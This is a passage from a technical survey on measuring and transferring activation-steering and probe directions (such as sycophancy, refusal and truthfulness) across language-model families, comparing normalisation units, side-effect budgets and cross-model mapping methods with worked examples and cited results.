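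The theory explains the repetition better than the inverted U in the audit. In this formula, the log ratio of the probabilities of "Paris" and "Tokyo" changes linearly with $\alpha$, so it cannot rise and then fall. Wu and colleagues measured that kind of contrast and still saw it decline, so the decline probably comes from something the simplified model leaves out, such as the nonlinear layers after the injection.

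The effect also grew towards the later layers, and every Qwen3 model steered best about 80% of the way through. That was the deepest option on the main grid, but a separate sweep that went to 90% also put the optimum near 80%. At a hand-picked point two thirds of the way through, with a steering vector as long as the residual vector, the share of concepts that passed all the specificity tests was 0.50, 0.88, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 from the smallest model to the largest. With held-out selection, it was 0.71, 1.00, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.75. The hand-picked layer was too early for all five models, but its results could be mistaken for a collapse of steerability in the larger ones.

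The best layer also depends on the test, so an operating point chosen for one kind of test is a poor default for another. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions about behaviours and chose layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, only about 40% of the way through. Late layers may suit concept words because a direction added there acts almost directly on the choice of the next word.

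### Why some difference-of-means vectors are longer

Tan and colleagues define steerability as the slope of a behavioural score against the multiplier on the raw steering vector. A longer vector gives a larger push for the same multiplier, so the slope depends partly on the vector's length, which depends on how well the individual examples agree.

Suppose each of $n$ pairs of texts gives an activation difference $d_i$ of length $L$, and the average cosine between two of these differences is $r$. Their mean $v$ then satisfies

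$$\lVert v\rVert^2 = L^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,r\right) \approx L^2 r$$

when $n$ is large. If every difference has length 10, the mean vector has length 9 when $r = 0.81$ but only 3 when $r = 0.09$, because conflicting components cancel. With a multiplier of 1, the first vector pushes the model three times as far as the second, although the two sets of texts changed the activations by equal amounts.

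*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found this pattern across 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the individual differences were long compared with their mean, a sign that they point in different directions. The shorter steering vector may explain part of the low steerability but is unlikely to explain all of it, because around half the samples for the least steerable behaviours moved in the wrong direction, and a longer vector would not fix that.

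Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure agreement with the ratio

$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}_i(d_i^{\top}u)}{\mathrm{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)},$$

where $u$ is the unit vector along the mean difference and rms stands for the root mean square. The mean vector can't be longer than $A$ times the typical individual difference. For sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, $A$ ranged from 0.42 to 0.98 across seven layers, so this ceiling more than doubled within one model.

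### Unit directions

The simplest correction divides the vector by its length:

$$\hat v = \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha\hat v.$$

Once each direction is scaled to unit length, steering adds a vector of length $\alpha$ regardless of how well the examples agreed. The projection score already includes this correction. The correction does not account for the scale of the residual stream, and Raj (2026) warns in *How Far Can You Steer?* that giving vectors equal length does not make multipliers comparable across layers or models.

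Sadeghi and Becker measured within-class variances of about 0.01 per coordinate in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.1 and 63 to 84. One raw unit along a typical direction is therefore about ten standard deviations in Llama and roughly a seventieth of one in Gemma, so the remaining problem can be large.

Steering strengths may not be comparable across numerical formats. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a residual norm of about 430 in a Qwen model compressed to 4 bits per weight, compared with about 50 in 16-bit models. A strength of 60 in the compressed Qwen was the same fraction of the norm as a strength of 2 in Llama.

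### Fractions of the residual norm

Dividing by the length of the residual vector gives

$$p_{\text{norm}}(x) = \frac{\hat v^{\top}h(x)}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}, \qquad h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v.$$

The score is now the cosine between the activation and the direction, and $c$ is the size of the push relative to the activation. Multiplying the whole residual stream by a constant changes neither. Some researchers use the norm of each token they steer, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026). Others, including Raj, use an average for the layer. The choice should matter little within one model, because *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) found that norms at the last token of a prompt typically varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% across questions in four models.

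A strength of 1 can mean different things in different papers. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) defines one unit as the length of the difference-of-means vector, which was 33 to 59 in the steered layers. The residual norms in those layers were 244 to 391, so defining one unit as the residual norm would have made a strength of 1 about seven times larger.

Setting steering strength as a fraction of the residual norm equalizes the relative size of the push across models, but not its effect. Sadeghi and Becker reported residual norms of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma. A push of 10% of the norm disturbed Gemma's predictions on neutral text about 100 times as much, so they used 1% for Gemma.

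A rough calculation suggests that much of the hundredfold difference in disturbance arises because a push of 10% of the norm is larger relative to the within-class spread in Gemma than in Llama. Summed over all coordinates, the within-class variances correspond to a spread of about 6.4 in Llama and 3,900 to 5,200 in Gemma. The push has length 1 in Llama, about a sixth of the spread, and length 4,000 in Gemma, nearly the whole spread. Much of Gemma's norm must come from a component that hardly varies between texts of the same class, and dividing by the norm treats that component as signal. Since the disturbance grows with roughly the square of the push, this would account for a factor of about 25 to 40, but not the full hundredfold difference.

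### Standard deviations of the projections

One can avoid counting a constant component by measuring how unusual a projection is within its own model:

$$z(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sigma} \quad\text{or}\quad z(x) = \frac{p(x)-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the projections on a set of reference texts. Both versions equalize the spread and cancel a uniform rescaling. Subtracting the mean also cancels a constant offset in the activations.

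Subtracting each model's own mean can erase the change a developer is looking for. If an update raises the sycophancy projection by four units on every text, the mean also rises by four and the standardized scores stay the same. When two versions share coordinates, developers can avoid this by using the old version's mean and standard deviation for both. The scores also depend on the reference texts, because a more varied set increases $\sigma$ and shrinks every score.

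The same idea works for the gap between two groups of texts. The discriminability index $d'$ is the difference between the groups' average projections divided by their pooled standard deviation. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, behaviours with a higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved the wrong way. *What Can We Actually Steer?* had found no such relationship for the raw gap. The two papers used different behaviours, so this isn't a clean test, but it fits the view that a gap is hard to interpret without knowing the spread within the groups.

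### A fixed side-effect budget

Another approach is to compare steering effects at equal disturbance to the model's predictions. Let $N$ be a set of neutral texts, and let $p_0$ and $p_\alpha$ be the next-token probabilities without and with steering. The side effect is

$$K(\alpha) = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_\alpha(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in units called nats, and is zero if steering changes nothing. The researcher raises $\alpha$ until $K$ reaches a chosen budget $\kappa$ and reports the steering effect at that point.

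For small pushes, Luo and colleagues give the approximations

$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,v^{\top}Fv, \qquad \Delta s \approx \sqrt{2\kappa}\;\frac{v^{\top}\nabla s}{\sqrt{v^{\top}Fv}}.$$

Here $s$ is the behavioural score, $\nabla s$ is its gradient, and $F$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly the predictions respond to a small push in each direction. Doubling the length of $v$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the effect stays the same. It also stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, provided the steering vector changes along with it. Stretching the axes, which distorts cosines and norm fractions, therefore doesn't change the effect measured with this budget.

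A divergence budget applies only to steering, and it equalizes disturbance only on the chosen texts. Sadeghi and Becker measured divergence at the next token of 200 Wikipedia sentences and point out that equal divergence there need not mean equal disruption of the task. The size of the budget is also a choice. Theirs were between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, while *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) used 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 nats per token, fixed before test scores were seen. By the approximation above, going from 0.002 to 0.05 would make the steering effect five times larger.

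Steering in a random direction with the same budget can also change behaviour. In Qwen3-14B, at about 0.1 nats, the vector Luo and colleagues built to reduce sycophancy moved the score by 4.23, and one in twenty random directions moved it by more than 2.35. In a harder test, which used directions built from the same pairs of texts but with the signs of the differences flipped at random, one in twenty moved it by more than 4.12. An easily disturbed model could therefore appear more steerable for reasons unrelated to sycophancy, unless the comparison includes such controls in both models.

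The wording of the test can matter more than any of these corrections. At the budgets they chose, Sadeghi and Becker found truthfulness effects of 0.33 in Llama, 0.60 in Qwen and 0.56 in Gemma. After they removed an instruction from the prompt and changed a separator, the effects were 0.25, 0.51 and 0.19, which moved Gemma from a close second to last. The models' order also depends on the concept, since Llama had the smallest effect for truthfulness in the original set-up but the largest for sentiment.

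### Selecting the operating point

Held-out selection, as in the audit, compares the best that steering can achieve in each model. The choice of units matters less, because any unit leads to the same best strength if the grid is fine enough. But the models may be steered by very different amounts, with different side effects. A finer grid also gives a model more chances to do well. Wu and colleagues used a coarser grid for models above 14 billion parameters, and warn that these models' pass rates, such as 0.38 for Qwen3-32B, are not comparable with those of the smaller models.

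Selecting on word probabilities alone can also favour strengths that ruin the text. The audit's main grid started at 0.25 of the residual norm and the coarse grid at 0.5, but in the Paris example Llama was already repeating itself at 0.35. To avoid this, Xenos and colleagues count only results where fluency and relevance to the prompt both stay above 85%.

Raj limits the loss of capabilities instead. For seven behaviours in four models, the procedure first picks a layer using behavioural questions. It then picks the strength with the largest effect among those that keep the accuracy loss on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, judged by the lower end of a 95% interval. The layer and strength then stay fixed for the final test on new questions.

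Behavioural effects carried over well from the selection data to the test data, with a rank correlation of 0.945. Capabilities were harder to preserve, and only 37.5% of the nonzero operating points passed both the behavioural and the capability tests at the 1-point budget, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Some of the failures at 1 point may be due to sampling error. If steering changes whether an answer is correct on 5% of 1,500 questions, the margin of error is about one point, so even a harmless intervention could fail.

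When comparing two versions of a model, researchers can test the newer version at both the old operating point (layer and strength) and a newly selected one, just as they would test both the old vector and a new one. If only the new point works as well as before, the best layer or strength has probably changed.

### A ranking that depends on the unit

Normalization can change which model scores higher. Suppose model A has an average sycophancy projection of 6, a residual norm of 50 and a standard deviation of 4 across texts. The corresponding figures for model B are 30, 500 and 10.

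| Unit | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw projection | 6 | 30 | B |
| Fraction of residual norm | 6/50 = 0.12 | 30/500 = 0.06 | A |
| Standard deviations | 6/4 = 1.5 | 30/10 = 3 | B |

The ranking flips because B's norm is ten times A's, but its projections are spread only two and a half times as widely. This can happen when a large part of B's residual stream is the same for every text, as it seems to be in Gemma.

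RMSNorm removes the overall scale of the residual stream, which is a reason to normalize scores by the stream's norm. But later layers can learn to ignore a constant component and amplify small differences, which is a reason to normalize by standard deviation instead. The three numbers for each model are not enough to determine which of the two models is more sycophantic, which requires separate ratings of their answers.

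## Carrying directions from one model family to another

Re-extraction gives each model family its own sycophancy direction, and no choice of unit can show whether two of these directions represent the same thing. Researchers test this by carrying a direction from one model into another and checking whether it still detects the trait or changes behaviour there. The models usually differ in width (the length of the residual vector), so researchers first have to map the direction into the second model's activation space.

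### Building the map

To fit a map, a researcher usually records both models' activations at the last token of the same texts. The tokenizers may split a sentence differently, but if the text stops at the end of a word, the last token falls on that word in both models. Ridge regression then finds the matrix $M$ and offset $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_x \lVert h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b\rVert^2 + \eta\lVert M\rVert_F^2,$$

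where A is the source model, B is the target, and the second term penalizes large entries in $M$. The penalty keeps the map from fitting noise. Predicting a single target coordinate from Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 weights, and Sadeghi and Becker, who used this method, had 12,800 texts to fit them. The texts were Wikipedia sentences without concept labels, so the map could not simply learn the concepts they tested afterwards.

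They fitted one map from model A to model B and another from B to A. Following the two transformation laws, they multiply a steering vector by $M_{A\to B}$. A probe requires the inverse of that map, so they use the reverse map in its place, which gives $w_B = M_{B\to A}^{\top}w_A$.

Orthogonal Procrustes replaces $M$ with a rotation or reflection $R$. After subtracting each model's average activation, the researcher computes $\sum_x h_B(x)h_A(x)^{\top}$, factors it by singular value decomposition into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and sets $R = UV^{\top}$. Dropping $\Sigma$ removes all stretching. If the widths differ, $R$ keeps at most as many dimensions as the narrower model has. The reverse map is $R^{\top}$, so $R$ maps steering vectors and probes in the same way.

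Model stitching tests a map by running text through it. The early layers of one model process the text, the map converts their output, and the later layers of the other model finish the prediction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained two affine maps together, one in each direction. Their training objective added up the error of each map and the error after a round trip through both, so that the maps would nearly undo each other. (A crosscoder can also carry directions, through a dictionary it shares between the models.)

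Anchor coordinates avoid fitting a map at all. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, gave every model the same 300 anchor prompts, subtracted the model's average anchor activation, and scaled each result to unit length. Stacking these vectors as rows gives a matrix $\hat A$, and a direction $v$ gets the coordinates

$$u = \hat A\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

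Each of the 300 numbers is the cosine between the direction and one anchor. For example, suppose a model of width two has three anchors at $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The direction $(1, 0)$ then has the anchor coordinates $(1, 0, -0.6)$. A second model, of width three, has its corresponding anchors at $(0, 0, 1)$, $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, -0.8, -0.6)$. Its direction $(0, 0, 1)$ also has the anchor coordinates $(1, 0, -0.6)$, so the two directions match perfectly even though one has two components and the other has three.

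To steer a new model, Kim and Han average the anchor coordinates from several source models and multiply the result by $\hat A^{\top}$ of the new model. This only approximately reverses the first step. In the example, it turns $(1, 0, -0.6)$ into $(1.36, 0.48)$. The third anchor pulls the result off axis, so its cosine with the original direction is 0.94.

Rotating a model's activations or multiplying them all by one factor leaves the anchor coordinates unchanged, but stretching some axes more than others changes them. Both this method and Procrustes therefore work best if the models differ by little more than a rotation and an overall scale. Ridge regression can also correct for unequal stretching, but that extra freedom makes an accidental match more likely.

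### Transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma

Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested two main concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, on each of the six ordered pairs of models, for twelve cases in total. In each case they compared the carried direction with the one derived from the target model's own examples.

They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Chance is 0.5, so they subtracted 0.5 from the AUROCs of the carried probe and the target's own probe, then divided the first result by the second. For steering, they divided the effect of the carried difference-of-means vector by the effect of the target's own vector, with both at the target's side-effect budget.

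| Source and target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

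The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, while the carried steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect. Probes did better in eleven of the twelve cases. On a third concept, whether a model can answer a factual question, probes kept 89% to 96% and steering vectors kept 30% to 79%.

Before running the tests, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong sharing as a ratio of at least 0.8 and weak sharing as a ratio below 0.5. By this rule, nine of the twelve cases are inconclusive, mostly because the steering ratio fell between the two thresholds. Two sentiment cases, Llama to Qwen and Gemma to Qwen, count as sharing both the probe and the steering vector. Truthfulness from Llama to Gemma counts as sharing only the probe. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the advantage of probes as a tendency in three models. Every case also shares a model with most of the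 others, so eleven successes out of twelve are much weaker evidence than eleven independent successes would be.

Part of the probes' advantage comes from using AUROC as the measure. The targets' own probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and this close to the maximum of 1, a large loss of separation lowers AUROC only a little. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of its $d'$ (the gap between the two groups in standard deviations), its AUROC only drops to about 0.90, which is 84% of the above-chance value. Measured by $d'$, the carried probes kept 65% to 79%, and they did better than steering vectors in nine cases, compared with eleven by AUROC. Those nine include all six truthfulness cases but only half of the sentiment ones.

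The maps may explain some of the steering loss. They accounted for 48% to 70% of the variance in new Wikipedia sentences, but only 13% to 47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A steering vector can lose its effect because the target model represents truthfulness differently or because the map translates it inaccurately, and these results cannot distinguish the two causes. For this reason, Sadeghi and Becker would classify a case as sharing neither direction only if the map fit concept texts nearly as well as neutral ones, and no case met that condition.

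A map that misses most of the variance can still transfer a probe well, because the probe depends on one direction among thousands and the map only has to be accurate along that direction. The overall fit is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular trait will transfer.

Using the wrong law caused much larger losses than the imperfect fit did. When Sadeghi and Becker mapped probes into Gemma using the law for steering vectors, the probes kept between −10% and 17% of their above-chance performance. Steering vectors mapped from Gemma using the law for probes had almost no effect in Llama or Qwen, while the same vectors mapped correctly had 62% to 81% of the full effect.

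This creates a problem for projection scores, which use a steering vector to read activations. Gemma's own difference-of-means vector for sentiment barely separated positive from negative reviews, with an AUROC of 0.63. The vectors from Llama and Qwen separated Gemma's activations better, with AUROCs above 0.76, provided they were mapped as probes. When mapped as steering vectors, difference-of-means vectors read the target model's activations about as well or as poorly as the target's own vectors did. A persona vector carried into another family therefore gives one of two different projection scores, depending on whether it is mapped as a probe or as a steering vector.

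### Concepts that transfer and concepts that do not

Models of one family are an easier case, because they have the same tokenizer and similar training data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues stitched together models of different sizes within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families, but the maps between them still lost information. When text passed through the first 20 layers of Gemma 2 2B and then the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the average prediction loss was 3.28 nats per token, compared with 2.36 for the 9B model alone and 2.52 for the 2B model alone. Stitching from the 9B model to the 2B model gave a loss of 2.73.

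Probes again transferred well. Across eight classification datasets, a probe trained on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model was about as accurate on activations mapped from the 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained directly on the larger model.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues made a steering vector for each of several European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on parallel text in that language. They used each vector to make the model answer English prompts in that language. They then carried the vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B and tested them on 163 prompts, none of which asked for another language. On average, the carried vectors raised the share of answers in the intended language, but for individual languages they tended either to work as well as the target model's own vectors or to do almost nothing.

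An average transfer ratio of 0.5 can mean that every concept loses half its effect, or that half the concepts transfer fully and the rest fail. In these tests, vectors for more common languages tended to transfer better, and vectors for formatting instructions transferred less well than those for languages. If persona vectors behave similarly, successfully transferring a sycophancy vector would be weak evidence that a hallucination vector would also transfer, and each trait would need its own test.

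A separate analysis of GPT-2 by Chen, Merullo and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, then checked which sparse autoencoder features stayed active. Those that did, such as one for the last comma of a list, mostly transferred well. Features tied to content either transferred well or hardly at all. Character traits probably resemble the content features more closely, although the researchers did not test any.

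### How far a rotation gets

A rotation cannot stretch one axis to make up for a mismatch, so a successful rotation is stronger evidence of shared geometry than a successful general linear map. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which compared 17 base models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 families.

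For each word, they found the small change to the activations at a given layer that would most increase the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text, averaged over many contexts. They used these changes as their directions instead of subtracting averages. This gave every model thousands of labelled vectors. For each of 56 ordered pairs of models from different families, they fitted one rotation on 6,000 words and used it to carry the vectors of 300 other words from the first model to the second.

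Murphy and Brostow judged a carried vector by its side effects on the rest of the vocabulary. Steering towards "piano", for instance, should make "violin" more likely relative to "gravel". They ranked the changes for 2,499 other words and compared the ranking with the one that the target model's own vector produced. The rank correlation was 0.78 for vectors from the middle of the network and 0.72 for vectors from late layers. An unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation achieved about 92% of the linear map's correlation. Rotations fitted on mismatched words produced no correlation.

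Most of the remaining gap comes from rotating the vectors without stretching them. When Murphy and Brostow equalized the spread of each model's vectors across all directions, rotated them, and then restored the target model's spread, the correlations rose to 0.84 and 0.77.

Sadeghi and Becker's results for probes are consistent with this. A rotation fitted on the same Wikipedia sentences transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in ten of their twelve cases. The exceptions were the two sentiment probes transferred into Gemma, which kept 57% and 76% with the rotation, compared with 86% and 91% with ridge regression. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with rotated vectors, so the comparison applies only to probes.

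These results are compatible with Sweeney's finding that the best rotation between two generations of Qwen fitted much worse than a linear map. Sweeney measured how well each map reproduced entire activations, and much of an activation has nothing to do with the word or concept under test. A rotation can get that part wrong and still carry the relevant direction.

A rank correlation doesn't measure effect size. If a carried vector changed every word's score by a tenth as much as the target's own vector, the correlation would still be 1. Murphy and Brostow measured effect size in a harder test, using image classifiers that had never been trained on text. Vectors rotated from language models into these classifiers raised the correct class's score, but had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors. The reverse transfer reached 20%.

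When each model was steered with its own vector for the same word, the side effects correlated at only 0.44 to 0.45 between models. Two models can therefore have well-matched directions for a word and still change in rather different ways when steered with them. Single words also differ greatly from sycophancy, which shows up in whole answers rather than in one next token.

### Ten axes in anchor coordinates

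Kim and Han studied directions closer to behavioural traits. They compared instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 on ten axes, including refusal, sycophancy, toxicity and sentiment. They computed each direction as a difference of means from 100 pairs of prompts and used another 100 pairs as test data.

Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, directions for the same axis had an average cosine of 0.79 in anchor coordinates. The average between Gemma and these four was only 0.19. Gemma's direction for mathematics still had cosines of 0.62 to 0.63 with the others, but the cosines for factual knowledge and science were slightly negative.

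Kim and Han tried several depths for each model and kept the one at which its directions agreed best with those of the other families, so the choice of layer favours a high cosine. Detection doesn't seem to depend on this choice, since using five eighths of the depth in every model worked equally well.

The detection test used classifiers trained on the anchor coordinates of prompts from four models and tested on prompts from the fifth. One classifier predicted which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to. Its accuracy was 83% when the held-out model was from one of the four similar families, but only 16% for Gemma, where chance was 10%. Separate classifiers for each axis distinguished positive from negative examples with an average AUROC of 0.95 in the four families and 0.74 in Gemma. Results were nearly as good with two source models as with four, and with 75 anchors as with 300.

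To test steering, they built directions from the other four models, added them to Mistral, and compared the results with those from Mistral's own directions and a random one. Over the range of strengths they tested, the carried direction moved a sentiment score by 0.23, compared with 0.50 for Mistral's own direction and 0.07 for the random one. For a score contrasting anger with joy, the changes were 0.53, 1.17 and −0.12 respectively. The carried directions had a bit less than half the effect of Mistral's own, which is at the lower end of what Sadeghi and Becker found.

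The carried direction raised the refusal score by 0.22, and Mistral's own direction raised it by 0.31. On two benchmarks that supplied no examples for the direction, the carried direction raised the score by 0.43 and 0.46, and Mistral's own by 0.44 and 0.55. This score is the share of outputs that a safety classifier labels safe, so a harmless answer counts as a refusal. The directions for mathematics and bias did not transfer usefully. Strong steering in any direction, even a random one, reduced accuracy on mathematics, and the bias scores did not change steadily with steering strength even when Kim and Han used Mistral's own directions.

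### Behaviour or benchmark

Some of these axes may reflect where the prompts came from, because four of the ten take their positive and negative examples from different benchmarks. The mathematics axis, for example, contrasts grade-school word problems with non-mathematical exam questions, and the toxicity axis contrasts online comments with news articles. A direction could separate these groups by length, layout or topic.

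| Axis | Source of positive and negative examples | Average cosine, four families | AUROC, four families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Different benchmarks | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity | Different benchmarks | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Factual knowledge | Different benchmarks | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Science | Different benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Refusal | Same benchmark | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Sycophancy | Same benchmark | 0.85 | 1.00 |
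| Emotion | Same benchmark | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Sentiment | Same benchmark | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Racial bias | Same benchmark | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| Gender bias | Same benchmark | 0.65 | 0.96 |

The first four axes agree only slightly better across families than the other six, with an average cosine of 0.81 compared with 0.78. This suggests that differences between benchmarks aren't the main reason for the agreement, because the gap would then be much larger. The AUROC differs more, at 0.985 and 0.92, so detection on the first four probably does benefit from the contrast between datasets.

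The ten-way classifier is much more exposed to this problem. Kim and Han gave it only positive examples, because the negative ones came from such varied sources that it might have learned to recognize the dataset. But the positive examples come from different datasets too. Only two axes, gender bias and racial bias, share a benchmark. A classifier that recognized every benchmark perfectly and guessed between those two would be right 90% of the time, more than the 83% the actual classifier achieved.

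The classifier's errors also look like benchmark recognition. In Mistral it labelled every gender-bias prompt correctly but only 1% of the racial-bias prompts, and in Phi the pattern reversed. Kim and Han take this to mean that the two kinds of bias occupy one region of the shared space, but a classifier that had learned to recognize the benchmark both sets of prompts come from would make the same mistakes.

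The anchors add to the difficulty because several benchmarks supplied both anchors and test prompts. Twenty of the 300 anchors are grade-school word problems from the dataset used for the mathematics axis. No prompt appears in both sets, but twenty coordinates still measure how much a text resembles a word problem. Another twenty anchors come from XSTest, one of the two outside tests for refusal. The refusal classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on XSTest and 0.81 on JailbreakBench, which supplied no anchors, although Kim and Han attribute part of that difference to borderline prompts in JailbreakBench.

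Even the axes that use one benchmark measure something other than the model's behaviour. Kim and Han read every activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. Their refusal direction is the difference between activations for harmful and harmless requests, regardless of whether the model would refuse them. Two models could recognize harmful requests equally well and refuse them at very different rates. The persona-vector method avoids this particular problem by averaging over responses that show the trait.

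The steering results for sentiment and emotion are better evidence of shared behavioural directions than the 83% accuracy is. They are harder to attribute to benchmark recognition, because outside classifiers rated the text Mistral wrote and the carried directions outperformed the random one.

### High cosines without a shared direction

A fitted map can give a direction a high cosine with the target model's own direction even when the original direction was random. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found this in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* while comparing transformers with models such as Falcon-Mamba, which pass information between tokens through a recurrent state instead of attention. They fitted ridge maps on harmful and harmless prompts and sent random directions through them. The mapped directions had cosines of up to 0.515 with the target's own direction for harmful requests,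 far above chance.

A fitted map stretches some directions more than others. If the fitting texts differ mainly in whether they are harmful, the target model's activations vary mostly along a harmfulness axis, and the map learns to produce variation there. Even a random direction can then be tilted towards that axis after mapping.

Neutral fitting texts don't remove the problem. As a control, Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the labels of the source examples, computed a meaningless difference of means, and carried it over to the target model. The cosine between these vectors and the target's own vector was below 0.12 for 95% of them in the best case, and below 0.66 for 95% in the worst. A cosine of 0.6 would therefore be strong evidence for one pair of models but unremarkable for another.

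Anchor coordinates can raise cosines in a similar way, even without a fitted map. This can happen when the anchors lie mostly along one line. With anchors at $(0.99, 0.14)$ and $(-0.99, 0.14)$, for example, the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0.87)$ have a cosine of 0.50 in the original space but 0.97 in anchor coordinates. The average of 0.79 would therefore be easier to judge next to the average cosine between different axes. Kim and Han don't report that average, though most axes form distinct clusters in their scatter plot.

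Bosco and Srinivasan propose several controls:

- **Shuffled pairs.** They fitted the map on activations from mismatched prompts. The cosine on new data dropped from 0.95 to 0.17, so the high value depended on the correct pairing.
- **A shuffled rotation.** A probe carried by a correctly fitted rotation detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of 1.00, while a rotation fitted on mismatched prompts gave 0.33.
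- **Held-out categories.** They left out one category of harmful prompts at a time when fitting the probes and the rotation. On the hardest category, the target's own probe fell to 0.78 and the carried one to 0.75. Over all eight categories, the two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99.
- **Random directions without the leak.** For steering tests, they carried a random direction over and then removed its component along the target's own direction. Otherwise the control would contain some of the effect it was supposed to rule out.

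The third control is the most informative for measurement. Two probes that both score 1.00 could rely on quite different cues, but they would be unlikely to perform worse on the same categories. The correlation depends partly on that one hard category, though it was still 0.85 for Llama and 0.99 for Mistral when Bosco and Srinivasan left it out.

The paper describes the map between the models as a rigid rotation, which is true only after each coordinate is divided by its own standard deviation. With this rescaling, the rotation carried the direction over with a cosine similarity of 0.998 from both Llama and Mistral. Fitted on raw activations, it reached only 0.68 from Llama and 0.35 from Mistral. In the original coordinates, the full map, rescaling included, stretches some axes more than others, so it doesn't show that angles between directions are the same in both models.

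A low cosine can also be misleading, because a vector carried over from another model may still steer well. Sadeghi and Becker's sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own vector, yet they steered Gemma in the right direction with 72% and 70% of the full effect. This is probably because most of the length of Gemma's own vector is unrelated to sentiment. When Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the directions in both models for the variation within each group of texts, the cosines rose to as much as 0.50 and 0.64.

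This may also explain part of Gemma's poor results in Kim and Han's comparison, which used plain differences of means. A classifier trained on Gemma's anchor coordinates alone separated positive from negative examples in Mistral with an average AUROC of 0.92, close to the 0.96 that four source models achieved together. This suggests that Gemma doesn't represent these properties in a completely different way. The explanation is tentative, however, because the two papers tested different generations of Gemma.

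### The unit and the zero point

A carried direction that passes these controls supports the claim that one direction works in both models. It doesn't show that a score of 4 means the same in both, because each of these experiments discards the source model's unit and zero point before testing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score in the target by ten and adding 50 would not change it. For steering, Sadeghi and Becker scaled the carried vector to unit length and set its strength according to the target's own side-effect budget. Murphy and Brostow set the strength from the size of the target's activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues steered by fixing the activation's component along the vector at its average value on text in the intended language, which they remeasured in each target. Kim and Han's anchor coordinates do not depend on the length of a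 direction, and each model's own average is subtracted from its activations.

The transfer ratios don't provide a common scale either, because each is relative to the effect of the target's own vector. The truthfulness vector had nearly equal ratios from Llama to Qwen (0.64) and from Gemma to Llama (0.62). But the targets' own vectors moved the answer margin by 0.60 nats in Qwen and 0.33 in Llama, so the carried vectors moved it by about 0.38 and 0.20 nats, an almost twofold difference.

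An affine map contains a scale and an offset, so one could use it to convert the target's activations into the source's space and compute a score in the source's units. But the regression would distort that score. A map that explains half of the variance along the direction produces scores with only about 0.7 times the spread of the source's own scores, which makes the target look less extreme on every text.

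The offset causes a more serious error, the same one that subtracting each model's own mean causes. The regression sets the offset so that the average converted score equals the source's average on the fitting texts. If the target's projection is higher by the same amount on every text, the offset removes this difference, whether it came from more sycophancy or only from different coordinates.

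## Following one direction through the checkpoints of a training run

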